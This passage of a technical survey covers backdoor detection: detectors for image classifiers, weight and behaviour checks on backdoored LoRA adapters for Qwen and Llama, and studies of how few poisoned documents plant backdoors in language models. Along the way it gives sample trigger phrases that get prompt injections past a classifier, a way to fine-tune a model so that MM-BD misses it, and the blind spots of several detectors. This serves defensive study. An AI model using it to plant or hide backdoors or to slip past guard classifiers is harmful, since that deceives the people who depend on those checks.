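| Blend | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | not tested |
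| Trojan | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| BPP (reduced colour depth) | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | not tested |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 | not tested |
| Dynamic (trigger varies by picture) | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested | not tested |
| Adaptive blend | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.999 |
| Adaptive patch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.830 |

Reducing the reserved data hardly affected ranking. With 5% or even 1% reserved, the AUC was 1.000 for all seven attacks that Huang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The number of shadow models mattered more. For blended triggers on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.667 with two shadow models to 0.874 with ten and 1.000 with 20.

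The target models classified more than 92% of clean pictures correctly, so these results show a detector transferring from badly trained proxies to well-trained targets, which MNTD failed to do when Qiu and colleagues tested it. F1 also depends on the detector's threshold, so it is encouraging that all but two of the F1 scores were 1.000. Both exceptions were for blended triggers on traffic signs, where F1 was 0.965 with 5% of the data and 0.782 with 1%. The AUC was 1.000 in both cases, so even with 1% of the data the detector ranked the models correctly, but its threshold separated them poorly.

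Some of the other results are hard to reconcile with the perfect scores. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker poisons 0.3% of the training data with the blended trigger, and BPROM's AUC is 1.000. In a separate test of the same attack, the AUC is 0.607 at 5% poisoning and reaches 1.000 only at 20%. The theory predicts that more poisoning makes detection easier, which can explain the second test but not the perfect score at 0.3% in the first. Huang and colleagues describe the AUC as stable and don't discuss the conflict.

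A test with small triggers raises a different doubt, about what BPROM detects. On CIFAR-10, a 4×4-pixel adaptive blend trigger produced the attacker's label in only 1.6% of cases, so the backdoor did not work. BPROM still separated these models perfectly from clean ones. Poisoned data may distort a model without giving it a usable backdoor, or the detector may have picked up another difference in how the two groups were trained. Either way, BPROM's predictions in this test track whether a model was trained on poisoned data more closely than whether it has a working backdoor.

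BPROM's accuracy also depends on the external dataset. When Huang and colleagues replaced STL-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average AUC stayed at 0.995 for CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.900 for traffic signs. On traffic signs, the AUC for the WaNet attack was 0.500, which is chance. BPROM is also poor at detecting all-to-all backdoors, which have no single target region, whereas MNTD detected them well.

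### The comparison with MNTD

Huang and colleagues say MNTD achieves AUCs of 0.920 and 0.955 on CIFAR-10 and needs 256 shadow models. Xu and colleagues published those AUCs, but they used 4,096 shadow models to get them. They also tested a different network and much weaker targets, so the comparison doesn't directly test BPROM against MNTD.

BPROM also saves less compute than the drop from 4,096 shadow models to 20 suggests. Training it with 20 ResNet18 shadow models took 4.8 hours on one graphics card, about a quarter of an hour per model, while MNTD's small shadow models take seconds each. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) needed 32 hours to run MNTD on CIFAR-10 for *MM-BD*, using an older card. Setting up BPROM may therefore take several times less compute than setting up MNTD, not counting the extra compute BPROM needs for each inspection.

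### A different architecture

In one experiment with ResNet18 shadow models and MobileNetV2 targets, BPROM had an AUC and F1 of 1.000 on all three attacks tested (WaNet, adaptive blend and adaptive patch). MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns also use raw outputs as features, but they did much worse on unfamiliar architectures when Yang and colleagues tested them.

Prompting might explain the difference. It trains every model's outputs towards the same correct answers on the same new task, which could remove some of the variation between architectures. Nobody has tested this explanation, and one pair of architectures with three attacks is limited evidence. The transfer was also from a larger model, ResNet18, to a smaller one, MobileNetV2, which is less useful for studying large models than the reverse.

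### MM-BD: comparing a model's classes with each other

Some detectors avoid the problem of transfer by using no shadow models at all. Wang and colleagues' MM-BD looks for one class that stands out from the other classes of the same model. For each class $c$, it searches for the input that gives the class its largest possible lead:

$$r_c=\max_{x}\Big[g_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}g_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $g_c$ is the logit of class $c$, the raw score the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. The search starts from 30 random noise images and follows the gradient, so the user needs the target's weights but no clean data.

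Wang and colleagues expect the attacker's class to have an unusually large $r_c$ because the trigger is identical in every poisoned example, while real birds or trucks vary. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class and scores the labeled class of every training example at least $\tau$ above any other class. For a clean picture $x$ of class $s$, $(w_s-w_t)\cdot x\geq\tau$. If the attacker adds a trigger $v$ and labels the result $t$, then $(w_t-w_s)\cdot(x+v)\geq\tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_t-w_s)\cdot v\geq 2\tau$, so the trigger alone gives class $t$ at least twice the required lead over class $s$. Deep networks are not linear, so for them this argument is only an intuition.

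To decide whether the largest value $r_{\max}$ is abnormal, MM-BD fits a distribution $H_0$ to the values of the other classes and computes

$$p=1-H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. It flags the model if $p<0.05$. With ten classes, a value above 99% of the fitted distribution gives $p=0.09$ and passes, while one above 99.9% gives $p=0.009$ and counts as a backdoor.

The other classes thus replace the clean shadow models. The method assumes that most classes are clean and that clean classes have similar margins. The first assumption fails for all-to-all backdoors, where every class is a target. Wang and colleagues found that the margins still separated attacked classes from clean ones even then, but a user would need outside information, such as margins from known clean models, to set the threshold. Severe class imbalance in the training data breaks the second assumption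 and causes false alarms.

In the MM-BD paper's own CIFAR-10 tests, MM-BD correctly classified 87% of clean models and detected 77 to 100% of backdoored ones, depending on the attack. At its best threshold, MNTD correctly classified 73% of clean models. It detected 83% of backdoors with BadNets patches, 30% of those with single-colour patches and at most 10% of those with single-pixel changes. MM-BD took 27 seconds per model. MNTD is almost instantaneous once trained, so the 32 hours of preparation matter most to a user with one model from a new domain.

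MM-BD's false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 11.3% instead of the nominal 5%, although a significance level has the same meaning for every model and should therefore solve the threshold problem. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD has only nine classes from which to estimate $H_0$. A stricter cut-off of 0.005 removed the false positives and still detected 82% of backdoored models.

Other groups have had less success with MM-BD. In Huang and colleagues' tests, its average AUC was 0.838 on CIFAR-10 and 0.667 on traffic signs, far below BPROM's. These averages may understate MM-BD's performance a little, because the AUCs for the individual attacks are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they were computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the underlying $p$-values. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report on winning entries to the Rayan AI Contest, gives the unmodified method's accuracy in the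 contest as about 60%. An attacker who controls training can also evade MM-BD. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model to shrink the target class's margin and enlarge the others. MM-BD did not flag the model ($p=0.34$), although the trigger still worked 96% of the time.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe a related method that doesn't use gradients. They feed random vectors into a model's final layers and check whether the answers concentrate on one class. Their detector caught 99% of more than 6,000 backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of over 700 clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model. The user must be able to run the final layers separately, which a black-box service doesn't allow.

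### DeBackdoor: searching for the trigger

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) consider a developer who has one black-box model and a few clean pictures, and cannot train other models. One can define an attack by examples or by a description, and this developer has no examples, so DeBackdoor starts from descriptions of broad trigger types, such as patches, blended patterns, colour filters and warping. It then searches each type for a trigger that works. Teams in TrojAI also used trigger search, which they called trigger inversion.

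The natural measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of pictures that it sends to the attacker's label. This is awkward to optimise because a slightly better trigger often changes no labels at all. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. For a picture with the candidate trigger, let $\delta$ be the probability of the attacker's label minus that of the most likely other label. Over $b$ pictures, the score is

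$$\text{cASR}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta_i}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, each term is practically 0 or 1, so the score nearly equals the ordinary success rate. A smaller $\lambda$ lets the search detect small improvements.

The search uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving a patch or altering a pixel. It keeps improvements and, early on, often keeps changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. The standard setting is 10,000 steps on 32 pictures for each possible target label. A patch search on a CIFAR-10 model took about a minute per label, but covering all ten labels requires more than three million queries, which may be too expensive for a user who pays per query.

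On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, DeBackdoor had an AUC of 1.0 for every combination of dataset and trigger type except patches on handwritten digits, where it was 0.9. It beat MNTD and all 39 competition entries, including the best one, which was trained on the parameters of 1,000 labelled models. Popovic and colleagues attribute MNTD's weakness to a mismatch between the models it trains and the attacked models it has to classify. DeBackdoor can also find all-to-all backdoors by searching with pictures from one source class at a time.

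DeBackdoor's threshold is easy to interpret, since a model counts as backdoored if some trigger scores above 95%, but no single value works in every case. DeBackdoor can only approximate the trigger for LIRA, an attack whose faint noise differs from picture to picture. On CIFAR-10, models backdoored with LIRA scored 75% on average and clean ones 16%. The AUC was 1.00, but a 95% threshold would miss many of the backdoored models. Large patches cause false positives, because a 10×10 patch can redraw a digit in a 28×28 picture, and clean models then also score almost 100%.

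The trigger descriptions replace the labelled population and can be incomplete in much the same way. A new kind of trigger may go undetected until somebody writes a template for it. However, backdoored models often respond to simpler triggers that the attacker never intended, and DeBackdoor detected several unfamiliar attacks through such triggers.

MM-BD and DeBackdoor both depend on two features of image classifiers that language models lack: a short list of classes to compare or search, and inputs that can change by small amounts. Wang and colleagues warn that MM-BD's gradient search may not suit natural language, and Popovic and colleagues leave applying DeBackdoor to text for future work.

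## Backdoored LoRA adapters: from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Trigger search and class comparison are harder on language models than on image classifiers, but with a language model there is often a small LoRA adapter to inspect. Many people share fine-tuned versions of open models as these adapters, which contain only the changes to the base model. Adapters take little computing power to train, so a detector's builder can make dozens or hundreds that are known to be clean or backdoored, even for a base model with several billion parameters. It would take even less computing power to calibrate a detector once, on adapters for a small base model, and use it on adapters for larger ones.

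Lelle calibrated a behavioural detector and a weight-based detector on adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then tested both on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. The task, trigger and training settings stayed the same, so this is a cleaner test of the effect of model size than most.

### The calibration set

The small base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. Each adapter taught it to classify a user's prompt as either benign or an injection, meaning an attempt to hijack an AI system's instructions. The training set had 546 examples. To plant a backdoor, Lelle added copies of some of the injection prompts, with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front and the label changed to benign. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) An attacker who knows the phrase can use it to get injections past the classifier.

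The calibration set had 4 clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, three for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24. On average, the trigger worked on 31% of injection prompts with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24, so the set included both weak and strong backdoors. Accuracy on ordinary prompts averaged between 94 and 97% at every poisoning level, so a normal accuracy test would not have exposed any of the backdoors.

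The behavioural detector puts various phrases in front of the 60 injection prompts in the test set. For each phrase $p$, it records the share $r_p$ of these prompts that the adapter classifies as benign. With $m$ phrases, the two statistics are

$$\text{mean attack rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p,\qquad \text{outlier gap}=\max_p r_p-\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p .$$

The gap is large if one phrase works much better than the rest, and the mean is large if many phrases work. One adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples misclassified 53% of injection prompts when given the most effective phrase but 9% on average across all phrases, a gap of 0.44. The gap for a clean adapter was about 0.02.

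The weight-based detector uses the fact that LoRA stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. Lelle's adapters change 196 matrices. For matrix $j$, with $d_{\text{in}}$ columns and $d_{\text{out}}$ rows, the size of the change is

$$n_j=\frac{\lVert B_jA_j\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\,d_{\text{out}}}},$$

which is the root-mean-square change of a single entry. The detector's score is the standard deviation of the 196 values of $n_j$, so it is high if fine-tuning changed some matrices much more than others. Lelle tried 19 summaries of the weights, and this one separated the calibration adapters best. It takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

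Lelle set each threshold at the highest score of the four clean adapters, so there could be no false positives. The full list of test phrases included the exact trigger and five other RFC citations. Because a real user would not know the trigger, Lelle also tried the list without it, and then without any RFC citations.

| Statistic | AUC | Threshold | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
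| Outlier gap, exact trigger removed | 1.000 | 0.025 | 30 of 30 |
| Mean attack rate, exact trigger removed | 1.000 | 0.008 | 30 of 30 |
| Outlier gap, all RFC phrases removed | 0.908 | 0.028 | 25 of 30 |
| Mean attack rate, all RFC phrases removed | 0.925 | 0.006 | 26 of 30 |
| Spread of weight changes | 1.000 | 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 of 30 |

The lowest weight statistic for a backdoored adapter was only 1% above the highest for a clean one. The statistic also flagged adapters without a usable backdoor. Lelle scored three adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. All three scored above the threshold, although the trigger worked on at most 2% of prompts at these poisoning levels. The statistic seems to respond to poisoned training data whether or not the backdoor works, as BPROM did in its test with very small triggers. The behavioural detector gave the adapter with 5 poisoned examples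 almost the same scores as a clean one.

### The move to 7 billion parameters

Lelle then trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The larger model needed fewer poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. Five examples made the trigger work 26% of the time on average, while the small model had not learned the backdoor from that many. With 15 examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time on the large model and 31% on the small one.

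The behavioural detector correctly classified one clean and six backdoored 7B adapters with its old threshold. The clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.016, compared with 0.015 for a clean adapter on the small model. The backdoored adapters had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85, at least 15 times the threshold.

Lelle tested the weight statistic on more adapters, 4 clean and 19 backdoored, and its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.65. With only four clean adapters, that is indistinguishable from chance. Clean scores ranged from 0.578 to 0.632 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and backdoored scores from 0.573 to 0.642, so the old threshold of 1.052 would have flagged none of the backdoored adapters. Recalibrating would not have helped much, because the best of the 19 statistics had an AUC of 0.70 and caught only 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

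Lelle's explanation is that random variation between training runs outweighed the effect of the backdoor:

| Spread of weight changes (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of clean adapters | 1.043 | 0.613 |
| Average increase due to poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Increase divided by standard deviation | 4.2 | 0.26 |

At 7B, the score depended mostly on the random seed. Adapters with seed 1 scored between 0.573 and 0.600 at every poisoning level, while those with seed 42 scored between 0.623 and 0.642. Lelle attributes this to the adapter's random initial weights. However, the seed also determined the order of the training data and which prompts were poisoned, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the initial weights.

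Weak backdoors don't seem to explain this result, although nine of the 19 backdoored adapters had only 3 to 7 poisoned examples. The three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as the clean ones, 0.613, even though their trigger worked almost every time.

More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the random variation but would not reduce it. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with a baseline from several clean training runs. Subtracting the same average from every final score would not change the ranking, so the baseline would have to be applied before the final score is computed, for example to each matrix separately.

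The behavioural threshold probably transferred because error rates are comparable across models that do the same task. A clean classifier of either size makes few mistakes on injection prompts, whatever harmless phrase comes first. Weight changes have no such fixed scale. Their typical size was about 40% less uneven at 7B, even among clean adapters, perhaps because the larger model already did the task fairly well and needed less adjustment.

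### A different model family and different ranks

Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small model from another family. The behavioural detector again classified every adapter correctly with the old thresholds, but there were only four adapters, one clean and three backdoored. The outlier gap was 0.012 for the clean adapter and 0.17 to 0.60 for the backdoored ones.

On this model, the spread of the weight changes was useless, but their average size separated the adapters perfectly:

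| Weight statistic (AUC) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of changes across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average change, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average change, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average change, attention matrices | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Attention change divided by MLP change | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Adapters tested (clean / backdoored) | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 | 3 / 3 |

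(Attention matrices combine information from different words in a text, while MLP matrices process each position separately.)

The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence, since there were only three adapters of each kind and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. Even if the result holds, only the method transferred, because a user would have needed labelled adapters for the new model to know which statistic to use.

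The weights that change most are also not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. On Qwen 1.5B, poisoning enlarged the changes most in the MLP's "gate" matrices. Lelle took one backdoored adapter and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those of a clean adapter, four layers at a time. This cut the trigger's success from 73% to 10% at best for the gate matrices, and to 3% for the "down" matrices, where the changes had grown less. On Qwen 7B, the changes grew most in a third type, the "up" matrices. A detector that measures this growth therefore measures a side effect of poisoned training, which can vary with the base model even if the backdoor behaves the same way.

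Changing the rank hurt the weight statistic less than moving to 7B did. Only the threshold failed, being too high for rank 8 and too low for rank 32, and a user can set a new one for each rank. No threshold would have worked at 7B. At rank 8, the statistic ranked the adapters perfectly even though the trigger succeeded only 53% of the time. Lelle concludes that the behavioural detector transferred to every rank tested, but reports no scores for it at ranks 8 and 32.

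### When the test phrases miss the trigger

The behavioural detector can only notice a backdoor if one of the detector's phrases triggers it. On Qwen 1.5B, the detector did not need the exact trigger because the model had learned to react to almost any RFC citation. With 50 poisoned training examples, unfamiliar RFC citations triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations of other technical standards in the same format.

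When the list contained no RFC citations, the behavioural detector missed some backdoors that had 15 to 19 poisoned examples. The weight statistic caught all of those on the small model, so Lelle proposed flagging an adapter if either detector did. At 7B, the weight statistic can't catch the backdoors that the behavioural detector misses. Lelle's published behavioural scores at 7B come from the list with RFC citations, so they don't show how well the behavioural detector works at that size when the listed phrases are unlike the trigger.

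A builder can't use a small model to find out which phrases would activate the backdoor in another model. After training on the same trigger, Llama 1B reacted mainly to the word "per". On the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases that started with a lowercase "per" activated the backdoor about 90% of the time or more, and phrases without it did so 10% of the time or less. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless control, activated it 85 to 90% of the time because Llama's tokenizer splits off the "per". The detector did well on Llama even without RFC citations, but only because other phrases on the list happened to start with "per".

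Lelle then returned to Qwen 1.5B with another trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It worked 67 to 90% of the time in three adapters, but phrases unlike it had almost no effect. When Lelle removed the trigger and its close variants from the list, the backdoored adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029. The mean attack rate did a little better: two of the three backdoored adapters were above its threshold and the third was right at it.

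This experiment also produced a false positive, which Lelle doesn't discuss. The clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold, when the list included the trigger and its variants, even though the base model and rank were the same as in the calibration set. Each phrase is tested on only 60 injection prompts, so a single mistake adds 1.7 percentage points to that phrase's error rate. The threshold corresponds to between one and two mistakes on the worst phrase, and a longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to make two mistakes on the same phrase.

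A threshold of 0.10 would avoid this and would still have flagged every backdoored adapter that Lelle tested on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. But on the original calibration set, it would have caught only about 80% of the backdoored adapters. The detector's ranking seems to transfer more reliably than its threshold, provided the list contains a suitable phrase.

The task also made detection easier than it would be for a chatbot. A prompt-injection classifier has one obvious dangerous mistake, so the detector only has to count how often it occurs. With a chatbot's free-text answers, the builder would first have to decide which ones count as harmful.

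### One detector for each base model

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of their three base models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, so their 100% accuracy from weights alone is not evidence that a detector transfers between models.

For each base model, the calibration set had 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, and the test set had 50 of each. The clean calibration adapters covered eight datasets, including instructions, mathematics, questions and code. The backdoored ones used either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:" as the trigger, with 1, 3 or 5% of the training data poisoned. The test adapters were new, but they had the same two kinds of trigger, and the clean ones came from four of the same eight datasets. The perfect scores therefore apply to attacks and tasks like those used for calibration.

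Their detector looks at the singular values $\sigma_1\geq\dots\geq\sigma_r$ of each weight change, which measure its strength along $r$ separate directions. Two of its five statistics are

$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j \pi_j\log\pi_j,\quad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_i\sigma_i}.$$

$E$ is high and $H$ is low when one direction dominates. The statistic for heavy-tailed entries is the kurtosis.

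Kurtosis alone reached an average AUC of 0.98 across the four matrices on Llama, but only 0.83 on Qwen and 0.79 on Gemma. Overall size was the weakest statistic on all three models, at 0.57 to 0.61. Lelle, by contrast, found that measures of size worked best and that measures of how far one direction dominates were often close to chance.

The choice of clean adapters may explain the disagreement. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task, so a small increase in size stood out. An adapter for mathematics and one for film reviews probably differ in size for reasons unrelated to backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also examined only attention matrices, whereas Lelle found most of the growth in MLP matrices.

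The paper compared weight statistics across base models, using 2,104 adapters and a simpler set of features. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters for the same base model and −0.15 between adapters for different base models (1 means identical direction). Backdoors shifted the statistics, but the base model affected them more. The paper therefore treats the signature as specific to each model family and says that a new family needs its own labelled calibration set.

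The detector's performance depended much less on rank than on layer. On a combined measure of how separable clean and backdoored adapters were, from 0 to 1, it scored 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. Across ranks, it scored 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32. The rank results fit Lelle's finding that clean and backdoored adapters remain distinguishable when the rank changes, but they don't show whether a threshold from one rank works at another.

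All three base models have between 2 and 3 billion parameters, so these results do not contradict Lelle's failure at 7B. They show that a small set of weight statistics can work when the builder has hundreds of labelled adapters for the right base model.

### PEFTGuard's transfer tests

An earlier detector worked on larger models, and it too was trained separately for each one. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) released 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and a neural network that classifies them from their weights. Each experiment used only part of this collection, typically 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters, with 80% of them for training and validation.

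PEFTGuard reconstructs the full changes to two attention matrices in every layer and feeds them to its classifier, rather than reducing the weights to a few statistics. For Llama-2-7B, this means about a billion numbers per adapter. With a new classifier for each of seven base models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, the AUC was always 1.000. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy was still 97% with only 100 training adapters.

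So weights can reveal backdoors in 7B models. Lelle's statistics may have discarded too much information, or Lelle's backdoors may have left fainter traces. Sun and colleagues mostly used rank-256 adapters, which have far more parameters than Lelle's rank-16 ones, and poisoned 5% of the training data.

They also tested trained classifiers on new kinds of adapter, while keeping the base model the same:

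| What changed after training | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| From LoRA to QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA | 99–100% | 1.000 |
| From LoRA to AdaLoRA | 50% | 0.000 |
| From rank 256 to ranks between 8 and 2,048 | 96–100% | 0.995–1.000 |
| From one attack to another (12 combinations) | 50–95% | 0.66–0.99 |
| From three attacks to a fourth, with extra training methods | 90–95% | 0.92–0.99 |

QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA are variants of LoRA. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this caused the failure. An AUC of 0.000 means that every backdoored adapter scored below every clean one. Reversing the score would have given perfect detection, but a user would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to reverse it.

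A classifier trained directly on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, although the backdoors in that set worked only 11% of the time on average. Like Lelle's weight statistic, the classifier could detect poisoned training even when the resulting backdoor was unreliable.

PEFTGuard's threshold transferred across ranks, unlike Lelle's. Lelle's score measures magnitude and rises with rank. PEFTGuard may depend less on magnitude because it receives the whole pattern of changes, and the reconstructed matrices have the same dimensions at every rank.

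The four attacks used different triggers: a fixed sentence, a rare word, a particular sentence structure and a biblical writing style. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy was 64% or lower in 11 of the 12 combinations. The AUC was often much higher. For example, a classifier trained on the fixed-sentence attack had an AUC of 0.965 on the biblical-style attack but an accuracy of 64%. It ranked the adapters well, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

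Training on three attacks helped only when combined with contrastive learning and with averaging the parameters of three separately trained classifiers. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to examples with the same label. On the sentence-structure attack, accuracy was 68% with contrastive learning alone, 74% with averaging alone and 91% with both.

Sun and colleagues did not report a test across base models. A model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier, because each classifier only takes input of fixed dimensions. They tried shrinking the weight matrices of different models to a common size and say that detection still worked on the models used for training, but they leave detection on unfamiliar models to future research.

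### A retest, and a detector calibrated only on clean models

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) later used the PEFTGuard collection to compare weight-based detectors on Llama-2-7B, including a five-number version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. That version's AUC was between about 0.37 and 0.64 on news classification adapters. It did badly even on attacks it had trained on, with an AUC of 0.45 for the rare word and 0.41 for the sentence structure, so unfamiliar triggers can't fully explain the poor results.

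The 20-number detector keeps four attention matrices separate, and this collection contains changes to only two of them, so the result does not test that detector. It does suggest that perfect accuracy at 3 billion parameters is a poor basis for predicting how well such a compact summary will work on another set of adapters at 7 billion.

Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, also uses singular values, but it computes 16 statistics for each attention head in every layer, or about 49,000 numbers per adapter. Its AUC was at least 0.998 on familiar attacks and between 0.60 and 0.996 on unfamiliar ones, where it beat PEFTGuard in 8 of 12 combinations. Statistics of this kind can therefore work at 7B if they preserve enough detail about where the changes occur. Pitzalis and colleagues set the detection threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so their accuracy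 figures don't show whether a threshold would transfer.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites Lelle's result at 7B alongside TrojAI's conclusion that weight analysis works best on smaller models. Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples. It calculates how strongly a model's weight changes act on each token in the vocabulary, and compares this with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. If token $t$ has a score of $s_t$ in the suspect model, and its scores in the clean models have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $d_t$, the method ranks tokens by

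$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{d_t}.$$

The comparison is necessary because most of the raw score comes from the base model. Two unrelated clean versions ranked the tokens in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. These backdoors changed the models' full weights instead of using LoRA adapters.

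Khilar also reduced false alarms when the suspect model had a different training recipe from the clean ones. Without correcting for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling each model's changes to the median size among the clean models removed both false positives, and the method caught every backdoor. A similar correction might help with the differences in scale that made Lelle's thresholds fail.

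The method reduces the labelled population to about five clean models, but they must come from the same base model as the suspect. For a 7B target, the builder would have to fine-tune a 7B model several times. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters. The method also requires the trigger's effect to exceed the variation among clean models, a condition that Lelle's weight statistic did not meet at 7B.

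## Whether planted behaviour is the same in small and large language models

A detector fitted to small models is useless if the planted behaviour does not arise in them, and unreliable if it takes a different form there. Lelle planted the same backdoor in adapters for two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the larger model learned it from fewer poisoned examples. Several groups have planted the same behaviour in language models of different sizes without trying to build a detector, and their results help show how much the behaviour depends on size.

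### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on far more text. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, and used three random seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

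They measured the backdoor by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. For $n$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful backdoor. A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token in it had a probability of 1 in 20.

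With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Souly and colleagues taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

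Two effects may be cancelling out here. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but they also see more clean text, which could dilute the poison. Lelle's two models had the same training set, so only the first effect applied. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) also reports that larger models are easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. This pattern doesn't hold for every behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes another experiment, which taught models to give random or repetitive answers. In that experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model was less susceptible than those with 770 million and 3 billion.

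Souly and colleagues' result is encouraging for someone building a detector, because a 600-million-parameter proxy can learn the same simple backdoor as a 13-billion-parameter target from the same number of documents. But the backdoor makes the model output gibberish, which is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

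### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers train a language model further before they release it, so a backdoor planted early is a danger in the target model only if it survives that training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to have backdoors and then gave the models safety training. Souly and colleagues report that Hubinger's team found the backdoors more likely to persist in larger models.

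Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that planted behaviour increased steeply with model size, even among small models. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on the same amount of text, with 0.1% of it poisoned to make the models run an attacker's command after a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the models into command-line assistants, first by imitation of good answers, then by training on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

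| Parameters | Trigger that occurs in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that an attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of replies. Before the clean training, the backdoor rarely worked in models of any size, because they had not yet learned the chat format. It emerged in the first stage of that training and changed little afterward.

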